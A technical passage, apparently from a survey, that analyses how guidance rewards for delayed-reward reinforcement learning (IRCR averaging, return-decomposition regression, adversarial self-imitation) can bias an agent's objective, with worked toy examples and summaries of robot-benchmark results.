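Suppose the buffer in the example with a₁ to a₄ holds 1,000 episodes and never discards any. If the agent now always takes a₂ and then a₄, the average return for a₂ rises from 1.8 towards 2, while the average for a₁ stays at 1.2. The agent therefore strengthens its mistaken preference for a₂ by acting on it.

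The error shrinks if the agent explores. If it chooses at random 10 per cent of the time at each step, it takes a₁ in 5 per cent of episodes. It then usually continues with a₄, because the guidance already ranks the second-step actions correctly. New episodes with a₁ return 2.9 on average, and those with a₂ return 1.9. But the average for a₁ overtakes the average for a₂ only after about 6,900 new episodes, about 340 of them with a₁. A buffer that kept only the latest 1,000 episodes would drop all the misleading data after 1,000 new ones.

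New data therefore correct this kind of error if the agent keeps trying the undervalued action and follows it with good ones, and if the old episodes are discarded or outnumbered. An agent that reduces its exploration too early may never correct the error. The version of IRCR for small tasks keeps every return, while the version for robots keeps the latest 300,000 steps and the ten best episodes. In the example, those ten episodes would help because they would contain a₁ followed by a₄, but in a task with random rewards they might have the highest returns only because of luck.

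The preference for long episodes is harder to correct. Exploration does not remove it, because the averages contain no error, and the agent never resets R_min and R_max.

Gangwani and colleagues warn that if the behaviour policy gets stuck in one part of the task, "deceptive" guidance may trap the agent there too. They suggest combining IRCR with methods that encourage exploration. In *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead give more weight to past trajectories that pass through states similar to those in a demonstration, while still using the returns. This could help an agent whose own data are misleading, though a poor demonstration could presumably mislead it as well.

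Gangwani and colleagues also explain why they expect IRCR to improve despite this risk. They compare it to the cross-entropy method, which draws a set of policies from a probability distribution, measures their returns, moves the distribution towards the best few, and repeats. In IRCR, the past policies serve as the set. The guidance is positively correlated with the true return, so a policy that collects more of it should tend to earn more than the past policies did on average. Their argument is qualitative, and they leave a proof of convergence to future work.

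In the mixed-data example, the agent's new policy earns 2, which is better than the average return of 1.5 but less than the 3 it could have earned. When episodes differ in length, the new policy can be worse than the old ones. Suppose the past policies ended the episode well 80 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between the bad ending and the ten-step route. Their average return is 0.85, but an agent trained on the guidance switches to the ten-step route and earns 0.5. A single step of that route receives less guidance than the good ending, as it should, but the ten steps together receive more. The cross-entropy method avoids this error because it selects whole policies by their true returns.

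### The results on simulated robots

Gangwani and colleagues' gains with TD3, about 2,700 points on Hopper and 7,000 on HalfCheetah, are averages over five random seeds. The standard deviations of IRCR's scores were small by comparison, at 114 on Hopper and 918 on HalfCheetah. The researchers also trained a robot arm to insert a peg into a hole. On that task, SAC scored 104 with the delayed reward and 160 with IRCR, while a random policy scored 90.

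These tasks were unlikely to expose a harmful preference for long episodes. Ren and colleagues note that HalfCheetah has no early termination, so its episodes are all the same length. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and staying upright longer usually earns more true reward, so a preference for long episodes would help. The tests are better evidence about mixed data, because the buffers contained episodes from many policies. Any error from mixing the data was too small to prevent large gains, but the final scores don't show how much better the agent could have done.

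A year later, Han and colleagues reported less favourable results for IRCR with a reward every 20 steps. IRCR did badly on three tasks: Ant (a four-legged robot), Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Reacher (an arm that must touch a target). Han and colleagues concluded that IRCR is not a safe choice for delayed rewards.

Their experiment differed from the original one in several ways.

| | Original tests | Tests with 20-step delays |
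|---|---|---|
| When the reward arrives | At the end of the episode | Every 20 steps |
| What IRCR uses as guidance | The return of the whole episode | The reward of the 20-step interval |
| Steps per training update of SAC | 256 | 128 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Stored data | Latest 300,000 steps and ten best episodes | Up to a million steps |
| Number of runs | 5 | 7 |

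The most important change is to the guidance. Han and colleagues say that using the interval's reward worked better than using the episode's return, so the change did not handicap IRCR. But their results are for a modified algorithm in a different setting, so they don't contradict the original scores.

The comparison also included RUDDER and LIRPG, a method that adjusts an extra learned reward according to its effect on the true return. Both learned slowly on all tasks. Han and colleagues attribute this to PPO, which both methods use and which trains only on data from the current policy. The ranking therefore reflects the underlying algorithms as well as the guidance rewards. Han and colleagues' own method, which changes how SAC estimates values without changing the reward, performed nearly as well as SAC with undelayed rewards, so the tasks were probably not too hard for SAC with these settings.

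The experiment does not show why IRCR failed. The guidance may have biased the objective, or the signal may have been weak, since each step shares its credit with 19 others. A simple check would be to compare the failed agent's total guidance reward with that of the successful policy Han and colleagues trained on undelayed rewards. If the successful policy earned less, the guidance ranked the two policies wrongly. If it earned more, the failed agent had not learned to maximise its own reward. The check would be imperfect because IRCR has little data on states that only the successful policy reaches.

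Ren and colleagues returned to the original setting, with one reward at the end of each episode, and used 30 runs per task. Their method, randomized return decomposition, usually ended with a better policy than IRCR. They also tested IRCR with its original settings and with the standard ones for SAC. The original settings were more stable in most tasks, though the standard ones did better in some. IRCR's results thus depend on settings that Han and colleagues had changed. Two of IRCR's three inventors, Zhou and Peng, co-authored both later papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain its poor results.

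In one experiment, Ren and colleagues compare averaging with an alternative more directly. Their method predicts an episode's return from a random sample of its steps. With one step per sample, it reduces to averaging with division by episode length. Larger samples generally gave better results with the same agent and the same amount of data per update. This suggests that averaging itself hurts performance, although the cause could still be slow learning rather than a wrong objective. Averaging did better on one of four Atari games, RoadRunner, perhaps because it did not have to learn a reward from images.

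Newer work has done little to settle the cause. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares its method only with randomized return decomposition, on the grounds that the earlier paper had already tested IRCR. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) include IRCR among their baselines but compare methods by average episode return, which cannot distinguish a biased objective from slow learning.

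## How can fitting step rewards to the final return go wrong?

Averaging gives each step credit for everything else that happened in its episodes. Regression methods fit all the step rewards together so that their sum over each stored episode predicts its return. This removes two faults of averaging, but it works only if the return is a sum of step rewards and the data vary enough to distinguish each step's contribution.

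### Least-squares return decomposition

The usual method trains a function r̂ to minimise the squared difference between an episode's return R and the sum of its step rewards:

L = mean over stored episodes of ( R − [ r̂(s₀,a₀) + r̂(s₁,a₁) + … ] )²

The agent then trains on r̂ with an ordinary algorithm. In *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019), training repeats three steps. The agent collects new episodes, a neural network trains on all the episodes collected so far, and the agent updates its policy with the network's rewards.

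Regression corrects the error that averaging made in the previous section's mixed-data example. The actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ earned 1, 0, 0 and 2, but averaging favoured a₂ over a₁. In the regression, the rewards for a₁ and a₄ must add up to 3, and those for a₂ and a₄ must add up to 2. The reward for a₁ must therefore exceed the reward for a₂ by 1, however often each pair occurred. Regression also removes the preference for long episodes, because the rewards along a ten-step route that returns 0.5 add up to 0.5.

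If the true return is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action, and the data determine the total for every policy, then the fitted reward is return-equivalent to the true one, so an agent that doesn't discount has the same best policies under both. The individual step rewards can still differ from the true ones. For example, adding 1 to the rewards for both possible first actions and subtracting 1 from the rewards for both possible second actions changes no total.

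### What is proved about the fit

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) analyse the method for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where each step earns between 0 and 1. They describe an episode by a vector d that counts how often each state-action pair occurred. The expected return is then d · r, so estimating the rewards r is a linear regression with SA unknowns. They add a small penalty, with weight λ, on the size of the fitted rewards, which gives the regression a unique solution.

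Their error bound shows how the accuracy of the fit depends on the data. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the count vectors of all past episodes, and let A_D = DᵀD + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With high probability, every policy with expected counts d satisfies

| d · r̂ − d · r | ≤ ℓ √( dᵀ A_D⁻¹ d )

where ℓ grows very slowly with the number of episodes. The square root is small for a policy that visits well-covered combinations of steps and large for one that does not. The bound holds even though the agent chose its later policies on the basis of earlier data.

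Efroni and colleagues use this bound to direct exploration. One of their algorithms picks the policy with the highest sum of estimated return and uncertainty, so the agent tries policies whose returns it is unsure of. If the agent already knows how actions change the state, its total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes is at most on the order of SAH√K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Choosing the policy this way is computationally hard, so they also give practical algorithms that add random noise to the fitted rewards instead. If the agent must also learn how actions change the state, the bound on total shortfall rises to the order of S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√K.

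These are worst-case bounds and can be very loose. In a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the first bound puts the average shortfall below 1 after about 640,000 episodes, and the last one after about five billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The methods for robots use the same kind of regression, but they use neural networks and do not explore based on the uncertainty of the fit, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

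### When the return is not a sum

Suppose an agent again chooses a₁ or a₂ and then a₃ or a₄, and both first actions lead to the same state. This time the return depends on the combination of the two actions. The table gives the predictions of a regression fitted to equal numbers of each of the four possible episodes.

| Actions | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₃ | 0 | 0.75 |
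| a₁, a₄ | 3 | 2.25 |
| a₂, a₃ | 2 | 1.25 |
| a₂, a₄ | 2 | 2.75 |

The average return is 1.75. Episodes with a₂ average 0.25 more and episodes with a₄ average 0.75 more, so the regression predicts a return of 2.75 for an episode with both. An agent trained on the fitted rewards takes a₂ and then a₄ for a return of 2, although a₁ and then a₄ would return 3.

The error comes from assuming that the return is additive. Replacing a₃ with a₄ raises the return by 3 after a₁ and doesn't change it after a₂, but a fitted reward that doesn't depend on the first action must give a₄ the same advantage of 1.5 in both cases. More data in the same proportions would not fix this. If the state recorded the first action, the reward for a₄ could be 3 after a₁ and 2 after a₂, and the regression would fit all four returns exactly. Whether a return is additive therefore depends partly on what the designer includes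 in the state.

New data can help if it contains the kinds of episode in different proportions. Suppose the buffer starts with 250 episodes of each kind, and the agent now takes a₂ and a₄ but chooses at random 10 per cent of the time at each step. After about 1,940 new episodes, the regression predicts a higher return for a₁ and a₄ than for a₂ and a₄. Episodes with a₁ and a₃ have become rare, so errors on them add little to the total error, and the regression can fit the other episodes better. If the agent never explores, the gap between the two predicted returns shrinks but never reverses.

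Ren and colleagues give examples of returns that are sums: the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes and the number of products made in an interval. The assumption that a return is a sum is less plausible when people judge an episode as a whole. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research showing that people give disproportionate weight to a few remarkable moments.

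### When many step rewards fit the same totals

Even if the return is additive, the data may not determine the step rewards. Suppose again that the four actions earn 1, 0, 0 and 2, but the buffer contains only episodes with a₁ and a₃, which return 1, and episodes with a₂ and a₄, which return 2. Rewards of 0, 2, 1 and 0 fit both returns exactly. Under these rewards, the best choice is a₂ and then a₃, which has a predicted return of 3 but a true return of 0.

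A small penalty on the size of the rewards rules out this solution and leads to rewards close to 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the agent takes a₂ and a₄. That is still worse than a₁ and a₄, which return 3. The error bound for a₁ and a₄ stays large however many copies of the two stored episodes the buffer holds. But a few episodes with a₁ and a₄ are enough to determine the returns of all four combinations, because the total for the remaining combination then follows from the other three.

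The problem is severe for long episodes. A robot task with 1,000 steps per episode provides only one return for every 1,000 step rewards the network must estimate, and a flexible network can fit those returns in many ways. Ren and colleagues point out that some of these fits give the agent little useful guidance.

Some fitted step rewards also reward steps that merely accompany success. Suppose the agent in the watch-repair shop has always polished a watch once after a repair that earned 10, and never otherwise. Because the two actions always appear together in the data, a regression that favors small rewards gives each of them 5. If an episode has ten steps and a repair takes three, the agent can earn 40 in guidance by repairing the watch and polishing it seven times. It can earn 50 by polishing the watch ten times without repairing it, for a true return of 0. Adding that episode to the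 buffer would correct the regression, but only after the agent had made the mistake.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a less harmful case that they call "explaining away". A network may predict the return from late states, such as one that shows the sale price, and give no credit to the earlier actions that led there. The step rewards still add up to the correct total, so they don't bias the objective. But they arrive almost as late as the original reward, so they do little to reduce the delay.

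### How much a small error can matter

An error in each step's reward adds up over an episode. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, give a bound on its effect in a study of learned rewards for language models, and the argument applies to any task with H steps:

true gain ≥ gain under the learned reward − 2H × largest step error

The gain is the difference in expected return between a new policy and an old one. The learned reward can overstate the new policy's return by at most H times the largest step error and understate the old policy's return by the same amount, so the bound includes a factor of 2. With 1,000 steps and a largest error of 0.01, the bound guarantees a true improvement only if the new policy gains more than 20 under the learned reward. If an agent earns 3 per step and the largest error is a tenth of that, the threshold is 600, a fifth of the agent's total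 return.

The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. If the learned reward is too high by 0.01 at every step and all episodes have the same length, the error doesn't affect which policy is chosen. If one policy's episodes last 1,000 steps and another's last 200, the same error adds 8 more to the first policy's total learned reward per episode than to the second's.

However, a designer can't check the condition directly, because the true step rewards are unknown and the regression error is measured only on the returns of stored episodes. The largest step error may also occur in a state that isn't in any stored episode.

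A model with a low average error can still be badly wrong about episodes that are rare in the data. Suppose it overestimates the return by 5 whenever an episode contains one particular action, and predicts all other returns exactly. If that action appears in 1 per cent of the episodes in the data, the average error is only 0.05. But if the agent learns to take that action in every episode, the model overestimates every return by 5. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. For a given distribution of data, a low enough expected error guarantees a policy close to the best. But for any fixed error above zero, some distributions of data allow a much worse policy.

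Refitting the model on the agent's new episodes reduces this risk, since the overrated action soon becomes common in the data.

### Randomized return decomposition

Computing the regression loss for one episode requires a prediction for every step, which is expensive when episodes are long. Randomized return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, predicts the return from K steps chosen at random from the episode's T steps:

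L_K = mean of ( R − (T/K) × [ sum of r̂ over the K chosen steps ] )²

The scaled sum is correct on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and squaring turns this variation into an extra loss. Ren and colleagues prove that

L_K = L + mean of [ T² × Var(r̂) × w ],  where w = (1/K) × (1 − (K−1)/(T−1))

Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within an episode, so the method penalises rewards that vary a lot between steps. When K equals T, w is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one. When K is 1, w is 1 and the method reduces to averaging.

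The penalty can cause an objective bias even when the return is additive. In the mixed-data example, ordinary regression leads the agent to take a₁, and averaging leads it to take a₂. If w could take any value between 0 and 1, the choice would switch at about 0.23. With the robot experiments' setting of 1,000 steps and K = 64, w is about 0.015, far below the example's threshold, though the threshold would differ in another task.

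Ren and colleagues also tested a version that removes the penalty by estimating the variance from the chosen steps and subtracting it from the loss. In most of the robot tasks, with 30 runs each, the version with the penalty learned faster and ended with a better policy, even though its loss is a biased estimate of the ordinary loss.

The researchers give two explanations for why the variance penalty might help. When many reward functions fit the returns, the penalty selects a smooth one, which may generalise better. The penalty also makes the sampled loss less noisy, so the network trains more stably. The researchers conclude that the penalised reward seems closer to the true objective, but the scores alone do not establish this, because subtracting a noisy estimate of the variance could also have made the version without the penalty harder to train. To separate the two explanations, one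 could compute the ordinary loss on whole episodes, without sampling, and add the penalty in only one version.

Their test of different values of K is also hard to interpret, because a larger K weakened the penalty but also reduced the variety of returns in each update. They tried six values from 1 to 128 and kept the number of steps per update at 256, so each update used 256 episodes at K = 1 but only two at K = 128. Raising K beyond 64 helped clearly only on HalfCheetah, where episodes are longest on average.

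As a more direct check, they plotted the learned reward against the distance the robot moved forward at each step, using 1,000 steps from the first million training steps, and found that the two were highly correlated. This suggests that the method gave credit to the right steps, at least in states that the agent visited during training.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Another way to rule out misleading fits is to limit the reward model's inputs. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), a method that learns which parts of the state and action affect the reward and which affect the next state. GRD represents each possible influence as a link that can be on or off. It fits the step rewards to the return, trains a second model to predict the next state, and penalises the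 number of links. The policy receives only the parts of the state that affect the reward, directly or through later states.

They prove that the step rewards and the causal links are identifiable, meaning the distribution of the observed data can determine them. The proof assumes that the return is a discounted sum of step rewards, that no hidden variable influences both a cause and its effect, and that the statistical independences in the data match the causal structure. It doesn't establish how many episodes the method needs, and it doesn't apply to the four-episode example above, where the return isn't a sum of step rewards.

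On eight simulated robot tasks with five runs each, GRD scored higher than IRCR and both versions of randomized return decomposition. On HalfCheetah it scored about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the next best method. Part of the gain came from the policy's smaller input. When Zhang and colleagues gave the policy the whole state and kept the learned reward, scores fell on every task.

They also varied the penalty on links from the state to the reward in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. The table gives the mean score, its spread, and the share of the state that the reward model used.

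| Penalty | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 ± 55 (80%) | 159 ± 25 (78%) |
| 0.000003 | 217 ± 100 (68%) | 220 ± 102 (50%) |
| 0.000005 | 286 ± 77 (77%) | 262 ± 94 (66%) |
| 0.00005 | 141 ± 96 (25%) | 158 ± 90 (17%) |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to missing information. With too few inputs, they argue, the reward no longer reflects the agent's real goal, which would be an objective bias. They attribute the low scores without a penalty to irrelevant inputs. But after 500,000 steps, the reward models in the first and third rows used almost the same share of the state, and their scores differed by a factor of two. Which inputs the model kept may matter more than how many, and some of the difference may be chance because the spreads are so large.

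Qu and colleagues remove irrelevant information differently. They use a large language model's knowledge of the task to define several measures of performance, and learn the step rewards from those measures. This could prevent the network from crediting accidental details, but it also means the network can't credit any aspect of the task that the measures leave out.

### Letting the reward depend on history

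Lin and colleagues divide an episode into two parts at a random point and train a network to give each part a reward, so that the two rewards add up to the return. A single return then provides a training example for every possible cut, and each example has only two unknowns. The reward for a step is the network's output for the episode up to and including that step, minus its output for the part before that step.

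This difference depends on the whole history, so a second network learns its average for each state and action. This averaging brings back the assumption of additivity, although Lin and colleagues argue that rewards for parts of an episode relax it, since such a reward need not be a sum. In the four-episode example, the first network can learn all four returns exactly, but the second averages the reward for a₄ over the two first actions, so the totals are again 0.75, 2.25, 1.25 and 2.75.

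Liu and colleagues let the reward at each step depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on later steps. They compute it with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. In the example, a₄ can then receive different rewards after a₁ and a₂, which allows the rewards to fit all four returns. However, this more flexible model has even more ways to fit the same totals. Liu and colleagues warn that a poor fit gives the policy a significantly biased training signal, and they propose adding the unexplained part of the return back in.

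*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* takes a related approach to human feedback. It treats an episode as a collection of steps with a single label, the return, and learns hidden step rewards that can depend on earlier steps.

Tang and colleagues also drop the assumption that all steps count equally. Their model, CoDeTr, predicts a delayed reward as a weighted sum of step rewards, with weights that depend on the whole interval. They tested it on five simulated control tasks with three kinds of non-additive reward: the sum of the squared step rewards, the square of their sum, and a weighted sum dominated by the best steps. The squared values kept their original signs. The agent received these rewards at intervals of 5 to 500 steps.

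Squaring each interval's total reward can change which policy is best. An episode with two interval totals of 5 and 5 has a higher sum than one with totals of 9 and 0 (10 versus 9), but a lower sum of squares (50 versus 81).

Methods that assume the return is a plain sum of step rewards, including IRCR and randomized return decomposition, performed much worse than CoDeTr when the best steps dominated the return. With ordinary additive rewards, CoDeTr performed about as well as the best of these methods, so its extra flexibility did little harm in these tasks. Its weights stayed close to 1 when rewards were additive and peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards when the best steps dominated.

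The comparison supports the view that the wrong form of reward model harms the agent, but it does not show how much of the harm came from objective bias. Tang and colleagues ran only three trials per setting with non-additive rewards, and they did not compare the best policies under the learned and true rewards. Their model also trains on complete intervals but computes the agent's rewards from a window of recent steps, so these rewards may not add up to the reward the model predicts for a complete interval.

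### Fitting rewards with very little data

*Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* uses a statistical model in which similar steps have related rewards, so information about one step carries over to others. This helps only if the measure of similarity suits the task.

In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on experts to specify the causal links. Their agent, designed for a health trial, decides twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to suggest physical activity. Its reward is a weekly measure of how the participant feels about being active. Over 36 weeks, the agent makes 432 decisions for each participant but receives at most 36 rewards, since some surveys may go unanswered.

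One of their candidate designs divides each weekly reward among the 12 decisions using measurements taken in between, such as the participant's step count in the four hours after a suggestion. According to the experts' causal graph, frequent suggestions can become a burden, which affects the participant's feelings only a week later. Dividing up the current week's reward cannot account for a suggestion's part in this delayed effect, so the agent has to learn it from the rewards of later weeks.

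## How can a reward from a classifier of good and bad behaviour go wrong?

Averaging and regression both estimate the return associated with a step. A classifier instead measures only how closely a step resembles those in the agent's best episodes. The return determines which episodes count as good but has no further influence on the guidance.

### Adversarial self-imitation

The method adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 to train agents from an expert's demonstrations. In GAIL, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Guo, Oh and colleagues replaced the expert with the agent's own best episodes in *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (GASIL, 2018). Gangwani, Liu and Peng independently developed the same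 method in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018).

In each iteration, the agent runs its current policy and adds the new episodes to a buffer that keeps only those with the highest returns, for example the best ten. The discriminator then trains on steps from the buffer and steps from the new episodes. If D(s,a) is the probability it gives that a step came from the buffer, it minimises

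L = − mean over buffer steps of log D − mean over the agent's steps of log(1 − D)

and the agent receives the guidance reward

r̂ = −log(1 − D)

Guo and colleagues define D the other way round, as the probability that the step came from the current policy, so they write the same reward as −log D. Gangwani and colleagues also use this reward, but write the probability as a ratio of two estimated densities.

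With a perfect discriminator, the reward for a step would be log(1 + b/p), where b is the step's share of all steps in the buffer and p is its share of the agent's current steps. A step that is three times as common in the buffer as in the agent's behaviour gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39. A step that never occurs in the buffer gets 0. When the agent matches the buffer exactly, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for every step, so every step gets log 2, or 0.693.

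### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

Three rewards based on D are common. All three rise with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order, but they affect episode length differently.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 | Longer episodes |
| log D | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 | Shorter episodes |
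| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | Depends on the discriminator |

When D is 0.5, the discriminator does not distinguish the agent's behaviour from the buffer's, yet ten extra steps add 6.93 to the total under the first reward and subtract 6.93 under the second. Averaging past returns can also create a preference for long episodes.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the effect in a task with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before it finishes. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never takes it, but it lets the agent repeat the step from state 1 to state 2. That step makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps, so it earns 0.693. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so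 D is 2/3 and it earns 1.099. With γ at 0.99, the agent's detour earns 2.44 in total and the expert's direct route only 1.78. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms. They also label D one way when they train the discriminator and the other way in their reward formulas.)

Retraining the discriminator hardly helps. As the agent loops more, its steps into the goal become rarer and the reward for such a step grows. But this reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of loops, and it must reach about 34 before another loop stops being worthwhile. By then, the agent would be looping about 10¹⁵ times per episode.

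In some tasks this bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same reward. The agent scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, without seeing any demonstrations. Gangwani and colleagues also saw hopping emerge when they rewarded a group of eight agents only for long episodes and for behaving differently from one another. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything useful.

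The bias does harm when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on 600 human demonstrations of reaching for a block in as few steps as possible, or of pushing one block next to another. With the reward −log(1 − D), the arm failed completely.

They trace the problem to what happens after an episode ends, when the agent implicitly receives a reward of zero forever. The discriminator's rewards have no natural zero point, so zero may be much worse or much better than what the agent was earning before. Their solution is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, and to train the discriminator on that state as on any other. The return from the last step T becomes

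r̂(s_T, a_T) + γ r̂(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, every episode now gives a total reward of 0.693/(1 − γ), regardless of its length. If the expert finishes sooner than the agent, the absorbing state is more common in the expert's data, so the agent gets more reward for reaching it. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

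The fix has some drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a task with finite episodes into an infinite one and requires extra code around the environment. In self-imitation, the fix also makes the agent copy the length of its stored episodes, which may be longer than necessary.

### Rewards that can take either sign

A simpler remedy is to use the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) uses it for this reason, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that such rewards are unbiased.

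However, the reward favours either longer or shorter episodes whenever its average isn't zero. Early in training, a discriminator can easily recognise the agent's steps, so most of them earn a negative reward and the agent learns to end episodes quickly.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in simulated traffic, where a vehicle's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road. A more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, which weakens the incentive to avoid a crash. An earlier model added 5 to every reward to compensate. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the constant throughout training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. With the same model, this reduced the collision rate from 1.09 to 0.67 per cent on one dataset and from 1.38 to 0.70 per cent on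 another, averaged over seven runs.

On the second dataset, though, the average error in the vehicles' final positions rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres. Raising the target too far also made the driving less realistic. The method therefore lets the designer choose how strong the preference about length is, but doesn't remove it.

For robot tasks that end when the robot succeeds, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite shift, subtracting the highest possible reward from every step so that the agent always has a reason to finish. This is safe only if the agent can't end the episode by failing. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) presents a reward that stays between 0 and 1 and gives more stable training than GAIL's, but a reward that is never negative can still favour long episodes.

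### Resemblance is not value

Suppose the buffer holds nine episodes that return 5 and one that returns 100, all equally long and with no steps in common. The discriminator doesn't use these returns. It gives the higher reward to whichever behaviour is rarer in the agent's episodes than in the buffer, so the agent ends up choosing the better behaviour only 10 per cent of the time, as in the buffer, for an average return of 14.5. This particular error soon disappears, because the agent's new episodes with a return of 100 replace the others in the buffer.

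The error lasts if the agent never finds the better behaviour. Gangwani and colleagues built a maze where a region near the start gives a reward of 1 per step and a region behind a wall gives 10. They trained eight agents separately, and the agents got stuck in the nearer region because their buffers had filled with visits to it. Agents without self-imitation behaved similarly, so poor exploration caused the problem, though the guidance then also rewarded the agents for staying. When Gangwani and colleagues added a term that pushed the eight policies to differ from one another, several agents reached the better region.

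Self-imitation can also reduce exploration directly. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports that self-imitation makes language-model agents' choices too uniform, and counters this with a schedule of exploration rewards.

A buffer of the best episodes can also leave out whole parts of a task. In the watch-repair shop, the ten best episodes will all be repairs of the profitable brand. If the discriminator treats the two brands as unrelated, the agent gets no guidance reward for either repairing or refusing the loss-making brand. If the discriminator generalises from one brand to the other, repairing the loss-making brand looks more like the episodes in the buffer than refusing it does, so the agent learns to repair watches at a loss.

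The discriminator may also learn differences that have little to do with success. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot-arm policy to imitate a fixed set of episodes from a better policy. An early version of their discriminator told the two policies apart with nearly 99.8 per cent accuracy, but the robot's success rate went from 26.2 per cent before training to 25.4 per cent after. A weaker discriminator did no better, so the problem was not only that the policies were easy to tell apart.

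With other settings, the same approach reached 76.6 per cent, even though the discriminator received only the positions of the arm's joints and no information about the object the arm was meant to move. Most of the gain came in runs with a higher learning rate, so slow learning probably contributed to the early failures. Zhu and Wang changed several settings at once and tested a single task, so they can't separate the causes.

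Ignoring the value of individual steps sometimes helps. Guo and colleagues built a simple task in which an agent gets a reward of 5 or 10 for collecting some objects and -5 for collecting others. The objects with negative reward lay near the most valuable ones. An agent trained with PPO on the true reward learned to avoid that area and collected only one valuable object. An agent trained with GASIL as well kept imitating its best early episodes, which had passed through the area, and eventually collected two.

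### Lucky episodes

If returns are partly random, the best episodes may be the luckiest ones. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a risky one returns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. After 50 attempts at each, the agent has about ten episodes that returned 10, all from the risky action. These fill a buffer that keeps the ten best episodes, and the agent learns to take the risky action every time.

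Collecting more data makes no difference, because the failed attempts never enter the buffer. Averaging and regression would both get this example right, because they also learn from the 40 or so risky attempts that returned nothing.

Gangwani and colleagues describe a milder case, with two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0, one slightly more likely than the other to give 1. The buffer fills with successes from both, so the discriminator can't identify the better action. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs guarantee an improvement only in deterministic environments. They also tested GASIL on Walker2d with random noise in the agent's observations, and its lead over PPO grew. But observation noise doesn't reward gambling, so the test provides little evidence about this problem.

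Other ways of imitating success have the same weakness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) studies agents that learn to predict which action preceded a high return, and gives a gambling task in which they fail even with infinite data. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a similar test for methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. Those that assume the demonstrator could control the outcome may wrongly infer that the reward favours a risky path. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents that label each episode with the outcome it reached and then imitate it may not improve their policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

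Self-Imitation Learning by Oh and colleagues (2018), a related method without a discriminator, reinforces a stored action only if its return exceeded the agent's current estimate. In a random environment, this also favours actions that had lucky outcomes. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) extends the method and intentionally allows a positive bias in the value estimates to filter out poor past behaviour.

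### A reward that depends on the policy

The reward is log(1 + b/p), so it changes when the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an action accounts for every step in the buffer (b = 1) but only a tenth of the agent's steps (p = 0.1). Its reward is log 11, or 2.40. Once the agent always takes that action, the reward falls to log 2, or 0.693. Value estimates learned from the earlier rewards are then too high, which is an estimation bias.

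The theorem on changing potentials doesn't rule out bias here, because the guidance reward the agent receives is not subtracted later. The best policy under the guidance is also less clearly defined, since each policy leads to a different reward once the discriminator has adapted to it.

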